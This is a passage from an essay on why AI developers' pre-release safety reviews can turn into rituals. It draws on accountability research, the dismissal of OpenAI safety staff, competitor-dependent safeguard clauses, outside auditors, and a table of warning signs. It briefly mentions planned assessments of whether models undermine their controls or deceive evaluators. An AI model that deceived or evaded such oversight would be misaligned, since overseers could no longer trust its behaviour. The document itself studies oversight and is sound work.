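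The exercise could go wrong at such a firm if an analyst who wants to buy a company's shares writes the pre-mortem alone, as the last page of the memo recommending the purchase. Colleagues' private doubts would not come out, and the analyst could choose risks that are easy to answer. A developer would get much the same result by adding a "pre-mortem" box to its launch form and having the product manager fill it in.

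### Answering for the process or for the results

Developers might try to prevent this by holding people accountable for their part in the decision, but psychologists have found that the effect depends on what people are accountable for. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students invested in a product, learned that it had done badly and could then invest more. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision were less inclined to keep funding the product than those who expected to be judged on the results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people made better judgments when they had to explain their procedure, but not when they answered only for their accuracy.

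Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it helps only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend their choice. Reviewers who report to an executive with a published launch date therefore face both problems.

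A much longer experiment partly contradicts the early studies. In a ten-month tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Those accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, which helped others. Accountability for both gave some of each benefit.

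The forecasting tournament had many questions with clear answers, so its results could separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. An executive who makes five release decisions a year could be lucky for a long time. A developer could therefore judge reviewers by the accuracy of their many small forecasts in the decision journal, and judge the release decision mainly by its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, and specifies that the review will not focus on "substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that Anthropic published a risk report on time, which is different from judging the reasoning behind it. People in the experiments, by contrast, expected to explain how they had reached their judgment.

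### What an objector risks

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had publicly disagreed with the company's optimism about GPT-6 Astra. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

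OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

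The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak was told, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang was told that it was for accessing an executive's email. The company had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.
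- Balesni believes that the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company and had kept managers informed.

All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish, and it has good reasons to protect confidential information, since a leaked weakness in a safeguard could help attackers. Whichever account is right, cautious employees who can't tell what conduct led to the dismissals will avoid anything that looks similar, including legitimate conversations with outside testers. Korbak and colleagues believe this is already happening, but they have an interest in saying so, and there are no published figures on how many concerns employees raised before and after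 the dismissals.

When staff keep their worries to themselves, a clean review is less reassuring than the decision-maker realises. The letter asks OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce the problem whichever account is true. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives also asked the company to protect whistleblowers.

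Anthropic promises more in writing. Its staff can anonymously report violations of its scaling policy to any of several recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns. The best evidence about either company would be what happened to the people who used these channels.

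### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A review can also lose its effect when the standard it applies is lowered. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

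If every developer kept to that last condition, they could not push each other into weakening their safeguards, because the less protective of any two could never use the other to justify doing so. But safeguards are hard to compare when one company has stricter filters and the other checks its customers more carefully, and under this clause OpenAI itself would decide which was safer.

The strongest promises in Anthropic's policy depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If competitors will soon have one, Anthropic commits to matching their safeguards, with delays if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong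 safety argument. If there were four close competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, the chance of getting it about all four would be only 41% (0.8⁴). If even one competitor is both close behind and careless, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because, it argues, if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely accept this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They also point out that the promise had an escape clause in a footnote, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

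The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Critics and defenders of these changes disagree partly about whether a developer that paused would lose its influence or pressure others by its example. Nobody has tested this with a long pause.

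These clauses also change the question reviewers must answer, from whether a model is safe enough to whether it makes the world more dangerous than its competitors already do. Answering that requires information about competitors that reviewers mostly don't have. Anthropic makes the argument harder to use by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report in which such a comparison plays a major role.

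### Developers that stopped anyway

Developers have held back models even when it cost them money, which is the strongest evidence against a cynical view of release reviews. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 while it tightened its models' network access and permissions. The AI Safety Index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so its criticism of OpenAI doesn't account for the company's decisions after that date.

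These cases show that developers can heed a warning despite commercial pressure. They don't show how often developers do, because ignored warnings rarely become public and both of OpenAI's decisions followed recent security incidents.

### Fixed rules and the power to override

A developer can protect a review from the pressure of a launch date by deciding beforehand which results will stop the launch, as in the earlier invoice test and red team examples. Executives can still change the rule, but they have to do it openly. This is most useful if someone records each change and the date the test results arrived.

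A fixed rule can also give a company a reason to avoid triggering it. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a more dangerous level could have required very expensive security or even a pause. One answer is to have people who wouldn't be hurt by a pause do the measuring.

Rules written years ahead can also become outdated. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026, and admits that the concept "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of those changes were probably necessary. A few weeks or months before a particular launch, reviewers know what the model can do but haven't yet seen the decisive tests, so that seems a more realistic time to decide which results would stop the launch.

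The AI Safety Index recommends removing OpenAI leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A binding refusal by the engineers would have made a difference in the Challenger case, where managers overruled them in half an hour.

Two problems would remain. OpenAI's leaders choose the group's members, so they could replace anyone who refused too often. The group might also become too cautious if people blamed it for every incident but never for a needless hold. A less drastic option is to let the chief executive overrule the group, but only after giving written reasons and getting the board's approval. That would make a warning harder to ignore without giving the group an absolute veto.

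### Outside reviewers and auditors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover areas including access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether during training, internal use or tests. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether a reassuring report means that the assessors found nothing or that they couldn't look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such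 as deception.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House accord.

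That accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may be hired before the standards they should check against are settled.

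An audit's reliability also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the system for a random selection of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had others repeat some of the measurements and later rewarded accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as meeting the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Judging an AI model is also much harder than measuring pollution. But the incentives are similar if a developer can replace an auditor who gives it bad news.

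Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address part of this problem. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. However, outside review is required only if the Trust requests it or if the report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and their comments can arrive after the board has seen the report.

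### When rules become boxes to tick

Every remedy so far adds a rule, and people can satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. The surgical team can tick the checklist, the Nimrod's independent adviser can sign the form, and, as RAND found, an intelligence agency can require analytical techniques it has never tested. A developer under pressure could pass a safety audit by producing a large file that nobody with authority reads.

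Rules that require frequent testing can displace better testing. Anthropic originally required a full assessment of its models at least every three months. It found that this schedule led teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months in 2024. This explanation is plausible because a team with a deadline will repeat the test it already has, though it could also be a convenient excuse.

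After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short and have the people who operate the aircraft write them instead of outsiders. The new name is sensible because writers of a risk case have to look for dangers, when they might otherwise look only for reassurance.

The surgical evidence also suggests observing reviews directly, not just checking their records. An outsider could attend one release meeting in five, chosen at random, and note whether anyone discussed the findings or changed the plan. People behave better when watched, so these visits would probably make the review look somewhat better than it is.

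### Signs of a ritual

Any one sign in this table could have an innocent explanation, but several appearing together at launch after launch are stronger evidence that the review has become a ritual.

| Sign | Records that would show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The launch date comes before the test plan | Dated launch plans, customer contracts and test schedules | The schedule left time for repairs |
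| The scope shrinks as the launch approaches | The first and last versions of the test plan | A better test replaced an old one |
| Serious findings are still open at launch | A list of findings with owners and closing dates | The developer removed the feature concerned |
| Private doubts never reach the meeting | Estimates collected beforehand, compared with the minutes | Somebody resolved the doubts in the meantime |
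| The stopping rule changes after the results arrive | Dated versions of the rule and the test results | The test turned out to be faulty |
| Objectors leave or lose responsibilities | Staff changes in the year after an objection, compared with those of colleagues | They left for unrelated reasons |
| Leaders reject advice without explaining why | Each recommendation next to the decision and its reasons | The matter was urgent |
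| The review never changes anything | The launch plan before the review and the terms of release after it | The models were sound |

The last row needs particular care because a developer that has approved all 30 models it reviewed could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 10%, by the same arithmetic as for a red team that finds no failures. A review that refuses one model in 20 over the long run would approve 30 in a row about a fifth of the time. At five releases a year, 30 reviews would take six years.

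Refusals are therefore a poor measure on their own. A working review should more often lead to smaller changes, such as a week's delay, a removed feature or a limit on who gets access. If the developer saves the launch plan before each review, an outsider can count these changes after only a few releases and ask the people who made them whether they would have made them anyway.
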